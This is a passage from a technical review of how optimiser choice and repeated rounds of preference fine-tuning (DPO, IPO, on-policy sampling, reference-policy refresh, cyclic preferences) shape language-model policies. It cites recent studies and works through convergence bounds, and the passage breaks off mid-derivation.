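Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that at each step of Adam training, about 99% of gradients were non-zero, yet about 99% of the weights kept the same bfloat16 value. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical step moves a weight by about 3 × 10⁻⁶, but a weight of 0.01 must move about 13 times as far to change its bfloat16 value. The optimiser usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes can accumulate until they alter the bfloat16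 value.

The sparsity depends heavily on the number format. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which training entirely in 32-bit numbers removed it. For a 30-billion-weight model, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports weak sparsity in 32-bit numbers, 97.6% in a 16-bit format with finer rounding than bfloat16, and more in bfloat16 itself.

Rounding alone doesn't explain the gap between SGD and AdamW, because Mukherjee and colleagues used bfloat16 for every optimiser. In their Qwen3-8B runs, RMSProp left 86.47% of weights unchanged, close to AdamW, while SGD left 99.99% unchanged with or without momentum. The optimisers that don't rescale updates therefore changed far fewer weights. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that rescaling enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise remove. Miahi and Belilovsky expect that SGD could behave differently from Adam, but didn't test this.

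The type of training also affects how many weights change. Using a measure designed for bfloat16, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) finds 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, but typically only 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

The SGD result appears to have no published replication or rebuttal. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, cites work by Mukherjee and colleagues on sparse updates to support using Muon without momentum for reinforcement learning. The idea has therefore influenced practice, but the report doesn't test it, because it includes no controlled comparison with AdamW, SGD or ordinary Muon.

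### Switching between AdamW and Muon

A model's earlier training can affect which optimiser works best for fine-tuning it. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) pretrained two models with 561 million weights each, one with Adam and one with Muon, and fine-tuned each with both optimisers on Wikipedia text. They tuned the learning rates and averaged the results over three seeds. The table gives perplexity after fine-tuning as a fraction of its value before. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

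| Fine-tuning | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When all weights could change, switching optimiser worsened the result by 0.023 for the Muon-pretrained model and 0.009 for the Adam-pretrained one. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix, reduced these differences to 0.014 and 0.002.

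Qu and colleagues link the penalty to the optimisers' different implicit biases, which leave different structures in the pretrained weights. They suggest that switching optimisers disrupts this structure and that LoRA limits the damage by restricting the update. Their results with Llama 2-7B, a model pretrained with Adam, fit this account. On school maths problems, Adam scored 61.7% and Muon 57.4% with full fine-tuning, while both scored 59.6% with LoRA. LoRA closed the gap partly by lowering Adam's score, so the matching scores may also reflect how little either optimiser could change the model.

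Zhao and colleagues looked for the same penalty in models with 1.2 billion weights. They used seven mixtures of AdamW and Muon updates for pretraining and the same seven for supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of instructions. To isolate any benefit from matching the two stages, they subtracted the average effect of each pretraining mixture and each fine-tuning mixture. For matched pairs, the remainder ranged from −0.6 to +0.3 points on the average of six benchmarks, so matching gave no consistent advantage.

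When they continued pretraining on the original type of data, matching the optimisers helped if all pairs of optimisers shared one learning rate, but not if the rate was tuned for each pair. Poor tuning can therefore look like an optimiser mismatch. It can't fully explain Qu and colleagues' result, since they also tuned the learning rate. Their narrower fine-tuning data may be one reason the results differ.

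More pretraining complicates Zhao and colleagues' conclusion. These are their average scores after fine-tuning:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 24.7 | 27.6 |

After 24 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuning with Muon helps both models by a similar amount. After 193 billion tokens, it helps only the Muon-pretrained model, by 2.9 points. That gain is unlikely to be fine-tuning noise, because the standard deviations between fine-tuning seeds are 0.2 to 0.4 points, but the comparison uses only one pretrained model of each kind. Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers can choose the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers largely independently, but their larger-scale results support that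 advice less than their smaller-scale ones do.

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, also found that the amount of pretraining changes how the optimisers compare. They mainly asked which pretraining optimiser leaves a better starting point for fine-tuning. They did nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models with 30 to 600 million weights. They judged each model by how well it learned the new task and how much it forgot.

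After fine-tuning, Muon-pretrained models did better when pretraining data were scarce, and AdamW-pretrained models did better when they were plentiful. For one maths dataset, AdamW-pretrained models pulled ahead at 320 pretraining tokens per weight in the smallest models and at 10 in the largest. Muon-pretrained models were often worse after fine-tuning even though they had the lower pretraining loss throughout. Similarly, two models that tie after one round of preference fine-tuning may respond differently to the next.

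Li and colleagues found that models pretrained with AdamW consistently did better when fine-tuned with AdamW than with Muon. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' benchmark results, but the two teams used different criteria. Li and colleagues count forgetting against a model, and Zhao and colleagues also found that models forget less when the fine-tuning optimiser matches the pretraining one.

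In reinforcement learning on maths, Zhao and colleagues found little difference between AdamW and Muon. With Qwen3-1.7B, AdamW scored 77.8 on MATH-500 and Muon scored 78.2. On OlympiadBench, where the standard deviation between seeds was about 2, they scored 40.6 and 43.1. Muon's advantage was larger in tasks that require a model to take a series of actions. According to *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Muon raised GRPO's success rate late in training by 9.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 18.2) at the lower of two learning rates. At the higher rate the gain was 11 points, but the confidence interval included zero.

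Both reinforcement learning studies also measured how far training moved the policy from its starting point. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, AdamW generally moved it farther at a fixed learning rate. In the main GRPO comparison on action tasks, Muon moved it farther. Neither study's measurement shows how far apart the two trained policies are. Suppose a policy starts with equal probabilities for three responses. Moving to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) or to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) takes it equally far from the start, but the two resulting policies favour different responses.

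### Different training methods, same preference data

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured behaviour more directly, though it compared training methods and not numerical optimisers. It examined how post-training changes the positions that models take on contested questions. The researchers first applied supervised fine-tuning to Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion, using either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions.

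The researchers wrote 550 test questions covering 11 topics, based on prompts from people in 75 countries, and sampled five responses to each question at points during training. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each response supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the issue. In a check of 100 responses, two of the researchers agreed with its judgements 92% of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning had a large early effect that depended on the dataset. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its responses on immigration by 38 percentage points, while training it on Alpaca raised the supportive share by 15. Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference policy, corrects for response length and aims for a target margin between preferred and rejected responses.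 The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Topic and position | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Immigration, neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Immigration, oppose | 0 | +10 | −1 |
| Climate change, support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Climate change, neutral | −18 | −10 | −24 |
| Climate change, oppose | −1 | +10 | −3 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes small and attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses usually express similar values. SimPO's 27-point shift on climate change does not seem small, however. All three methods made the model less neutral, but PPO and SimPO moved it towards support, while DPO moved it mainly towards opposition. The researchers again found that the result depended on the training method when they used synthetic data in which the two responses expressed clearly different values.

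These results show that preference data alone don't determine a model's behaviour. The study's method can detect differences that a capability benchmark would miss, but its results aren't evidence about optimisers.

### What equal scores leave open

Two models that each solve 70% of a test's questions may both be right on as few as 40% of them. A program that checks only the final answer also ignores the model's explanation, but a human labeller may judge the answer by its explanation alone.

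Verifiable rewards also create many ties, since every correct solution earns the same reward. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, different update rules divided the probability between the tied responses differently. A penalty strength of 0.001 does little to prevent such differences in a run of 270 steps. We would therefore expect equal scores whether the optimisers had reached the same policy or different policies that solve equally many problems.

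SGD may not do as well under every preference method. The runs in which it kept up were online, whereas ordinary DPO is offline. This makes DPO closer to supervised learning, where SGD usually trains large language models poorly.

### The missing experiment

These optimiser studies cover a single round of reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, so none compares the response distributions of models trained with different optimisers over several rounds of human preferences. A later section describes an experiment with repeated rounds of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), but its subject is how overfitting carries over between rounds.

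A direct test would train several copies of one model, half with AdamW and half with Muon, using different seeds within each half. All copies would use the same prompts, pool of labellers, training method, penalty strength and rule for updating the reference policy. Researchers would tune both optimisers equally thoroughly and, after every round, sample each model's responses to prompts not used in training.

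They could use these responses to estimate the KL divergence between any two models. If models trained with different optimisers were no further apart than models trained with different seeds, the choice of optimiser would have no detectable effect. If they were further apart, researchers could ask them questions like those in the value-drift study to see whether the difference affected the positions they take.

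One version of the experiment should give every model the same comparisons in each round, and another should let each model generate its own. If the models drifted apart only in the second version, the optimiser's effect would depend on the data each model generated. After several rounds, the researchers could swap the two groups' optimisers. If each group then began to behave like the other, the current optimiser would matter more than the earlier training. If the groups kept their original differences, that would be evidence of path dependence.

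The version where models generate their own comparisons would be expensive. With five seeds for each of two optimisers, four rounds and 10,000 comparisons per model per round, it would require 400,000 human judgements. Replacing the labellers with a fixed reward model would be cheaper, but its judgements would be more consistent than people's, and disagreement among labellers can help lead different optimisers to the same solution.

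## Do successive rounds settle on one policy?

Each round starts from the policy the previous round produced, so a small difference between two optimisers could shrink or grow over successive rounds. To find out which, we can treat a round as a map from the current policy to the next. A fixed point of this map is a policy that another round leaves unchanged. We assume throughout this section that the raters' preferences stay the same, although in practice they may shift as the model changes.

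The current policy can affect the next round as the reference policy, as the source of the compared responses, or as the starting point for the weights. The first two change the optimisation problem in that round. The third matters only when the problem doesn't fully determine which policy the optimiser reaches.

### Keeping or replacing the reference policy

Suppose that every response has a fixed reward *r* and that each round finds its exact optimum, which is the reference policy multiplied by *e*^(*r*/β) and rescaled. If the developers keep the original reference policy, every round has the same optimum. The first round reaches it and later rounds change nothing. If they replace the reference policy with the latest model, each round multiplies the probabilities by *e*^(*r*/β) again, so after *k* rounds

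$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The policy after *k* rounds is exactly the optimum of a single round with penalty strength β/*k*. If two responses start with equal probability, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, the better response has a probability of 73% after one round and 99.3% after five. That probability approaches 100% as the rounds continue, however large β is.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) derive this collapse for REBEL, which fits changes in the policy's log-odds to differences in reward and replaces its reference policy every round. They regard the collapse as a failure, even though it maximises average reward, because the policy no longer reflects how strongly people prefer one response to another. For the same reason, they advise against replacing the reference policy in on-policy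 DPO.

Developers have a practical reason to replace the reference policy anyway. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains models that handle both images and text on progressively harder comparisons. In the later stages, the original reference policy gives some preferred responses almost no probability. Once the policy has learned to produce them, its margin relative to that reference is so large that the logistic function flattens and the gradient nearly vanishes. A new reference policy resets the margin to about zero, so training can continue. But after each reset, the next stage adds its own reward difference to what the policy has already gained, so resetting changes the final policy as well as the speed of training.

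A compromise is to refresh the reference policy only partly. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* models this with a parameter α between 0 and 1. The reference policy for round *t* is proportional to π_*t*^α π_ref^(1−α), so α = 0 keeps the original and α = 1 replaces it completely. With fixed rewards, let ℓ_*t* be the amount by which the log-odds of one response over another have risen above their original value, and let *g* be the reward gap between the two. Then

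$$\ell_{t+1} = \alpha\,\ell_t + \frac{g}{\beta}, \qquad \ell_t \to \frac{g}{\beta(1-\alpha)} \quad \text{if } \alpha < 1$$

The rounds therefore settle on the policy that is optimal for a single round with a weaker penalty, β(1 − α). The table shows the probability of the better response in the example above.

| α | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
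| 0.5 | 73.1% | 81.8% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| 0.9 | 73.1% | 87.0% | 98.4% | 99.995% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.3% | 100% |

Kim and colleagues propose a different correction that has the same effect. Developers replace the reference policy completely, but subtract a multiple of log(π_*t*/π_0) from the reward to cancel some of what earlier rounds added. If the multiple equals β, exact rounds give the same result as a fixed reference policy. If it is smaller, the rounds settle on the single-round optimum whose penalty strength equals the multiple.

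### Adding on-policy samples

With fixed rewards it makes no difference which responses the raters compare. It does under IPO, whose optimum depends on each response's average win rate against the responses in the sample. To allow for this, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* adds a second parameter, λ, for the share of sampled responses that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed source μ₀, such as an older model. With η = 1/β, an exact round of IPO is

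$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\Big(\eta \sum_k \mu_t(k)\,P(y \succ k)\Big), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\mu_0$$

The sum is response *y*'s average win rate against the mixture μ_*t*. At λ = 0 the win rates never change, and IPO behaves like the fixed-reward case with win rates in place of rewards. When λ is above zero, the policy affects its own target, because a response that becomes more common also becomes a more common opponent.

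The paper proves that the rounds settle if the map is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two policies by at least a fixed proportion. The proof relies on Banach's 1922 fixed-point theorem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the theorem as saying that a contraction on a complete space has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the map repeatedly from any start converges to that point geometrically. For example, the map that halves a number and adds 1 has one fixed point, 2, and each application halves the remaining distance to it.

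To apply the theorem, the paper describes each policy by its logits, shifted so that they average zero, and uses the ordinary Euclidean distance between these lists. The effect of the reference policy multiplies the distance between two policies by α. The effect of sampling is harder to bound. Turning logits into probabilities at most halves the distance, and turning probabilities into average win rates multiplies it by at most ‖*A*‖, where *A* is the matrix of preference probabilities minus ½ and ‖*A*‖ is the most that it can stretch a vector of length 1. The map is therefore a contraction if

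$$c \;=\; \alpha + \frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\,\|A\| \;<\; 1$$

In that case, every starting policy leads to the same fixed point, whatever the raters' preferences. Developers can meet the condition by refreshing the reference policy less, sampling less from the current model or raising β.

For *K* responses, the paper's general bound on ‖*A*‖ is (*K* − 1)/2. A language model can produce an astronomical number of responses, so the condition then requires an absurdly small η unless most pairs of responses are exact ties. A different measure of distance avoids this problem. Let *v* be the largest difference between two policies in the log-odds of any pair of responses. The absolute differences in their probabilities then add up to at most *v*/2, and this can shift the gap between two responses' average win rates by no more than *v*/2. The map is therefore also a contraction whenever

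$$\alpha + \frac{\eta\lambda}{2} < 1$$

for any number of responses. According to Kim and colleagues, standard implementations of preference fine-tuning set the penalty strength between 0.01 and 0.1. If IPO runs use similar values, this condition guarantees convergence with a fixed reference policy only when the current model supplies less than 20% of the samples at β = 0.1, or less than 2% at β = 0.01. Many pipelines that call themselves on-policy would fall outside it.

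Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, neither holds for three responses with Bradley–Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a fixed uniform reference policy, β = 0.1 and fully on-policy sampling. The best response still has a probability of 87% after the first round and 89% after the second, and then it barely changes.

### Collapse onto the favourite

The rounds can also settle on a policy that few developers would want. The paper's collapse theorem covers preferences that are strictly strongly transitive, which means they meet three conditions. People's preferences must put the responses in a single order. A response must beat one further down the order at least as often as it beats one nearer to it. Each response must also do better than the next one down against at least one opponent. Bradley–Terry preferences with distinct rewards meet these conditions.

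If α = 1, the policy converges to giving the top response all the probability, as in the fixed-reward case. If α is below 1, the fixed source of samples gives every response some chance, and the starting reference policy is uniform, the theorem guarantees that the top response's probability eventually reaches at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{\exp\!\big(\frac{\eta\lambda\delta}{2(1-\alpha)}\big) - 1}$$

Here δ is the smallest gap between neighbouring responses' win rates against the fixed source, multiplied by that source's share of the samples. The bound approaches 1 as α approaches 1.

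The factor λ in this formula is misleading. The proof multiplies the win rates by λ, which the update formula does not do. At λ = 0 the bound becomes uninformative, but concentration continues without any on-policy samples. Setting π_{*t*+1} equal to π_*t* in the update shows what happens at a fixed point π\*:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} + \frac{\eta}{1-\alpha}\,\big(\text{gap in average win rate}\big)$$

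For any λ, a fixed point is therefore the optimum of one IPO round with penalty strength β(1 − α), in which the opponents include the policy itself. If A and B are the only possible responses and people prefer A 73% of the time, A's win rate is 0.23 higher than B's however the developers sample. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the final policy chooses A 91% of the time if the reference stays fixed and 99% of the time if α = 0.5.

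The formula also shows that, with α below 1, the original reference policy's log-odds remain in the fixed point at full weight. This qualifies the paper's suggestion that a more diverse reference policy cannot prevent concentration because repeated rounds dilute its influence. The suggestion is fair for α = 1, where the accumulated win rates eventually outweigh any starting odds.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

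Suppose people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors. This can happen when they weigh qualities such as accuracy, brevity and tone differently from one comparison to the next. If each preference holds with probability ½ + *a*, and the reference policy and the fixed source of samples are both uniform, then the uniform policy is a fixed point, because every response wins half its comparisons on average.

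But the rounds may never reach it. Near the uniform policy, each round rotates any deviation and multiplies its size by

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3}}$$

If this value exceeds 1, a policy that starts close to the uniform policy spirals away from it and keeps oscillating. When the reference policy is completely replaced (α = 1), the value exceeds 1 for any penalty strength, as long as some samples are on-policy.

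When *a* = 0.3, α = 0.5 and λ = 1, each response wins 80% of the time against the one it usually beats, the reference is half refreshed and every sample is on-policy. The contraction theorem then proves convergence from any start for η below about 1.92 (β above 0.52). The uniform policy becomes unstable when η exceeds 5 (β below 0.2). Between these two thresholds, small deviations from the uniform policy die out, but the theorem doesn't rule out a lasting cycle further away. At η = 5, a small deviation rotates by 60 degrees per round, so it returns to its original direction every six rounds.

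A fixed reference policy doesn't prevent cycling if β is small. In one example, α = 0, β = 0.1, sampling is fully on-policy, and the policy starts at 40% for A and 30% each for B and C. The swings are small at first, but the policy gives A 77% in round 4, C 86% in round 5, B 86% in round 6 and A 85% in round 7. When the samples are mostly A, C has the highest average win rate because it beats A, so the next policy favours C. Only the raters' preferences differ from the transitive example, which settled at 89%.

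### Simulations with HelpSteer scores

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* uses HelpSteer to estimate how often such behaviour might arise. In this NVIDIA dataset, annotators scored model responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The paper takes four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of responses, it picks one of the five qualities at random and passes the difference in scores through the logistic function to get a preference probability. Of the resulting sets of preferences, 4,924 are strongly transitive and 118 are cyclic. The paper discards the rest, about a third of the total.

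They then applied the exact IPO update 3,000 times to each set, starting from a uniform policy. On the cyclic sets, average oscillation grew with both α and the product ηλ. One set settled when both were small but oscillated at α = 0.9 with ηλ = 0.4, and at α = 0.45 with ηλ = 8. On the transitive sets, increasing either value pushed the final policies towards a single response.

These simulations check that the theory's predictions hold beyond the symmetrical three-response cycle, but they involve no language model. They are also weak evidence about how common cycles are. Human annotators supplied the scores, but the comparisons conflicted because the researchers randomly chose which of five qualities to use for each pair. Averaging all five qualities for every pair would be closer to a mixed population of raters and would probably produce fewer cycles.

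Another test replaced the exact preference probabilities with estimates from five simulated judgements per pair and kept those estimates fixed throughout each run. The same broad patterns appeared, but where the policy oscillated strongly, runs with different estimates could differ substantially in the oscillation's start time, size and phase. The researchers showed these runs individually because averaging them could have hidden the oscillation.

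### What carries over to DPO

DPO has no closed-form update for general preferences, so the paper replaces the average win rates in the formula with the rewards that DPO would fit to the same comparisons. In this analysis, DPO shows the same kinds of behaviour as IPO, but at different parameter values.

The logistic function has a slope of ¼ at its centre, so DPO fits a small difference in win rate with a reward difference about four times as large. For rock-paper-scissors preferences, this changes the term *a*²η²λ²/3 to 16*a*²η²λ²/3. With *a* = 0.3, α = 0.5 and λ = 1, DPO becomes unstable at η = 1.25, compared with 5 for IPO. At the usual β of 0.1 or less, fully on-policy DPO would not settle under these preferences even with a fixed reference policy.

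The paper's convergence guarantee for DPO is much weaker than its guarantee for IPO. It requires λ below 1 and depends on the square of the lowest sampling probability of any response. With three responses, a uniform fixed source, and α and λ both 0.5, the guarantee applies only if β is above 144. Smaller values may still work, since on the rock-paper-scissors cycle with these settings, the uniform policy is locally stable as long as β is above 0.4.

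When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on which responses the raters compare, so λ drops out and each exact round multiplies the distance between two policies by α. If α is below 1, the rounds converge to a unique limit at every penalty strength. DPO can therefore cycle only when preferences depart from Bradley–Terry, but at α = 1 it collapses even when they fit the model perfectly.

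### How an optimiser's errors build up

So far every round has found its exact optimum, so all optimisers have been interchangeable. Now suppose that two optimisers start from the same policy and that each ends every round within δ of the policy that the exact map would return. If the map multiplies distances by at most *c*, the distance *D* between their policies satisfies

$$D_{t+1} \le c\,D_t + 2\delta, \qquad D_t \le 2\delta\,\frac{1-c^t}{1-c} \quad (c \ne 1)$$

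The first term is what remains of the existing gap, and the second covers the case where the two new errors point in opposite directions. For *c* below 1, the gap never exceeds 2δ/(1 − *c*). The table shows the bound for δ = 0.01.

| Factor *c* | 1 round | 5 rounds | 15 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 17 | none |

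If distance means the largest difference in any pair's log-odds, a gap of 0.04 can move a response's probability from 50% to at most 51%, so the optimisers would be interchangeable in practice. Without contraction, the bound on the gap grows every round. This bound is a worst case, since random errors would partly cancel. But the gap can grow as fast as the bound allows if two optimisers differ in the same direction every round, for example because one consistently gives more weight to formality.

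Both *c* and δ must use the same measure of distance, so a small δ is harder to achieve than it looks. A response with a probability of one in a million contributes almost nothing to the average loss, so an optimiser can come very close to the lowest loss while getting that response's log-odds badly wrong. When the comparisons do not settle a question, δ can be large. In the earlier example with length and formality, gradient descent and sign descent fitted the training pair equally well, but their margins on a new pair were 0.3 and −0.5. If a gap of 0.8 arose in every round and *c* were 0.5, the final gap could be as large as 1.6.

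The starting weights matter for the same reason. If no comparison bears on formality, the loss is the same for any value of the formality weight, so a new round that continues from the old weights can keep whatever value the last optimiser left there. In that direction the map behaves as if *c* were 1, even when the idealised map on response probabilities is a strong contraction. Restarting each round from a common checkpoint, as Meta's team seems to have done, stops that value from carrying over directly.

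*TPMM-DPO* (2026) raises a similar concern about iterative DPO, where the latest policy usually becomes the next reference. Noise in one round's labels then enters the next round's objective, and the paper argues that repeated rounds may amplify such errors. The fixed-reward formula supports the claim that errors carry over, but not that they grow. An error in the log-odds persists in full at α = 1 and halves every round at α = 0.5. For exact rounds to amplify the error, it must also change the feedback, for instance by changing which responses the raters compare.

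In the rock-paper-scissors example at β = 0.1, a run that starts with 40% on B instead of A goes through the same sequence shifted by one response. In round 5, the original run gives C 86% and the shifted run gives A 86%. The two runs never favour the same response in the same round, although they use the same preferences and exact updates. An optimiser that affects the phase of such a cycle can therefore determine which response the released model prefers.

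Training runs have tested only part of this account. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) ran repeated cycles of DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to see whether personality traits would become stronger. In one version, each cycle started from the previous cycle's model and used it as the reference policy. In the other, each cycle started from the initial model and used that as the reference policy. The second version did not amplify either of the two traits reported for it, luckiness and misanthropy. This fits the prediction that a fixed reference policy prevents accumulation, but the starting weights were also reset each cycle, so the result can't show which of the two matters.

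### Better data in later rounds

Kim and colleagues analyse on-policy DPO with a fixed reference policy and show that sampling from the current model can reduce the error δ from round to round. Under their assumptions, the target policy is the same in every round, and a single round with unlimited data would reach it. With limited data, the first round falls short because the initial model rarely produces responses that are likely under the target policy, so the comparisons contain little information about them.

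Their coverage number *C* compares how much the features of responses vary under the current policy and under the target. A *C* of 100 means that, in the worst direction, the target's responses vary 100 times as much as the current policy's. A high number is bad because raters seldom see responses that differ in that direction. If the first round has enough comparisons to bring the policy somewhat closer to the target, the second batch has better coverage, which makes the second estimate more accurate, and so on.

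Kim and colleagues prove that, with a large enough batch in each round, the error shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. The batch must be at least roughly proportional to *C*, measured for the worst policy as far from the target as the initial one. To reduce the error in the weights to ε, an offline method that samples only from the initial model needs on the order of *C*/ε² comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of *R*²/ε² and *C* log(*R*/ε), where *R* bounds the distance between the initial and target weights. With *C* = 10,000, *R* = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,000,000 comparisons for the offline method and 39,000 for on-policy DPO, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Under a slightly stronger assumption about coverage, the first and last rounds need most of the comparisons.

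For the question of optimisers, the main advantage is that every round has the same target policy. A mistake in round 3 can affect which responses raters compare in round 4, but it doesn't change the target. If later rounds still have adequate coverage, the final error depends mainly on how well the last round does.

The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a log-linear policy with fixed features, a target that this policy class can express, and responses from the target that vary in every feature direction. It also assumes that each round minimises the DPO loss exactly within a ball of fixed radius. These conditions make the solution unique, but real training doesn't meet them. A language model's features change during fine-tuning, human preferences only roughly follow Bradley–Terry, and a run of a few epochs stops before reaching the minimum. Assuming exact minimisation also excludes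 differences between optimisers that could matter in practice.

Kim and colleagues report that on-policy DPO improved steadily over successive iterations, while some existing methods got worse. This is evidence that fresh samples help in practice, but scores can rise even if the policies aren't approaching the theorem's target.

They also propose a sampler that needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a distribution that developers can compute before training, chosen to make the comparisons informative about every feature. The sampler's guarantee doesn't depend on coverage. But computing that distribution requires considering the possible responses to every prompt, which isn't feasible for free-form text without some approximation.

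### When the model supplies its own rewards

In self-rewarding training, the model both writes the responses and judges them. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the error after *T* rounds, and the initial model's contribution to that bound decays exponentially with *T*. This result is much narrower than a proof that the starting point stops mattering.

In this setting, a response's reward is its log-probability under the current model, which is also the reference policy, so no raters are involved. An exact round therefore multiplies the log-odds between any two responses by 1 + 1/β. At β = 1, this squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the initial model gives three answers probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the first answer has 98.6% after five exact rounds. If the first two probabilities were swapped, the second answer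 would end at 98.6% instead.

The theorem bounds how often the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less, with δ now a tolerance chosen in advance. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound for *n* samples per round is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

Here *c* is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer to any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The initial model enters through κ₀, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability it gives its most likely answer. κ₀ is high when these probabilities are low.

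The bound therefore covers the model's confidence in its favourite answer, whichever answer that is. Exact rounds push policies with different favourites further apart. Only the single number κ contracts, although Fu and colleagues describe the process as a contraction.

Even for confidence, the exponentially decaying term makes up at most half of the bound. Because *c* is a minimum over all rounds, including the initial model, κ₀ can't exceed 1/*c*, so the decaying term is never larger than the term that remains. An initial model with low confidence still affects the bound through *c*, however many rounds follow.

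The proof also assumes that the model class contains each round's optimum, that *c* and γ are above zero, and that β is at most about 1/√*n*. With 10,000 samples, β can be at most about 0.01, and at that value one exact round multiplies the log-odds by 101. Practical self-rewarding systems often prompt the model to grade its answers instead of using raw log-probabilities, and these grades can disagree with the model's initial ranking. In the theorem's setting, nothing outside the model corrects that ranking. If two answers start with almost equal probabilities and one optimiser's first-round error changes which is more likely, later rounds make the model nearly certain of that answer.

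## Can the choice of update rule stop the rounds from cycling?

When people's preferences form a cycle, repeated rounds of fine-tuning can keep switching between responses, as on-policy IPO did in the previous section. Other update rules converge under the same preferences. A cycle has no best response, so we need a new definition of the solution before we can compare these rules.

### From a best response to an equilibrium

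No reward function can produce the rock-paper-scissors cycle, because the rewards would have to satisfy *r*(A) > *r*(B) > *r*(C) > *r*(A). Such a cycle can arise even if every individual is consistent. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) gives an example with three annotators. One ranks the responses A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

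It is unclear how common such cycles are among language model responses. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue that the Bradley–Terry model is too restrictive, partly because reward models predict only about 70% of choices correctly. But ordinary disagreement between raters would also limit accuracy. Ye, Xiong and colleagues also trained two judges from the same Llama 3 model and data, one that scores each response separately and one that reads both together. The second was more accurate on reasoning problems (94.8% against 87.8%) and about equally accurate on chat. The difference may only mean that comparing two answers is easier than scoring one.

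*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward with a game. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. When preferences among three responses cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy gives each response a probability of one third and wins half the time against any opponent. A policy that always answers A would usually lose to one that always answers C.

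The equilibrium also changes less abruptly when the mix of raters changes. In one of Munos and colleagues' examples, three groups of raters, nearly equal in size, together produce a cycle of preferences. The reward-maximising policy always gives one response if one group is slightly smaller than the others, and a different response if that group is slightly larger. The equilibrium barely moves between the two cases. The example leaves out the KL penalty, which would make the reward-based policy change gradually too.

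### Why the penalty makes the equilibrium unique

With a KL penalty for each player, the first player's payoff is

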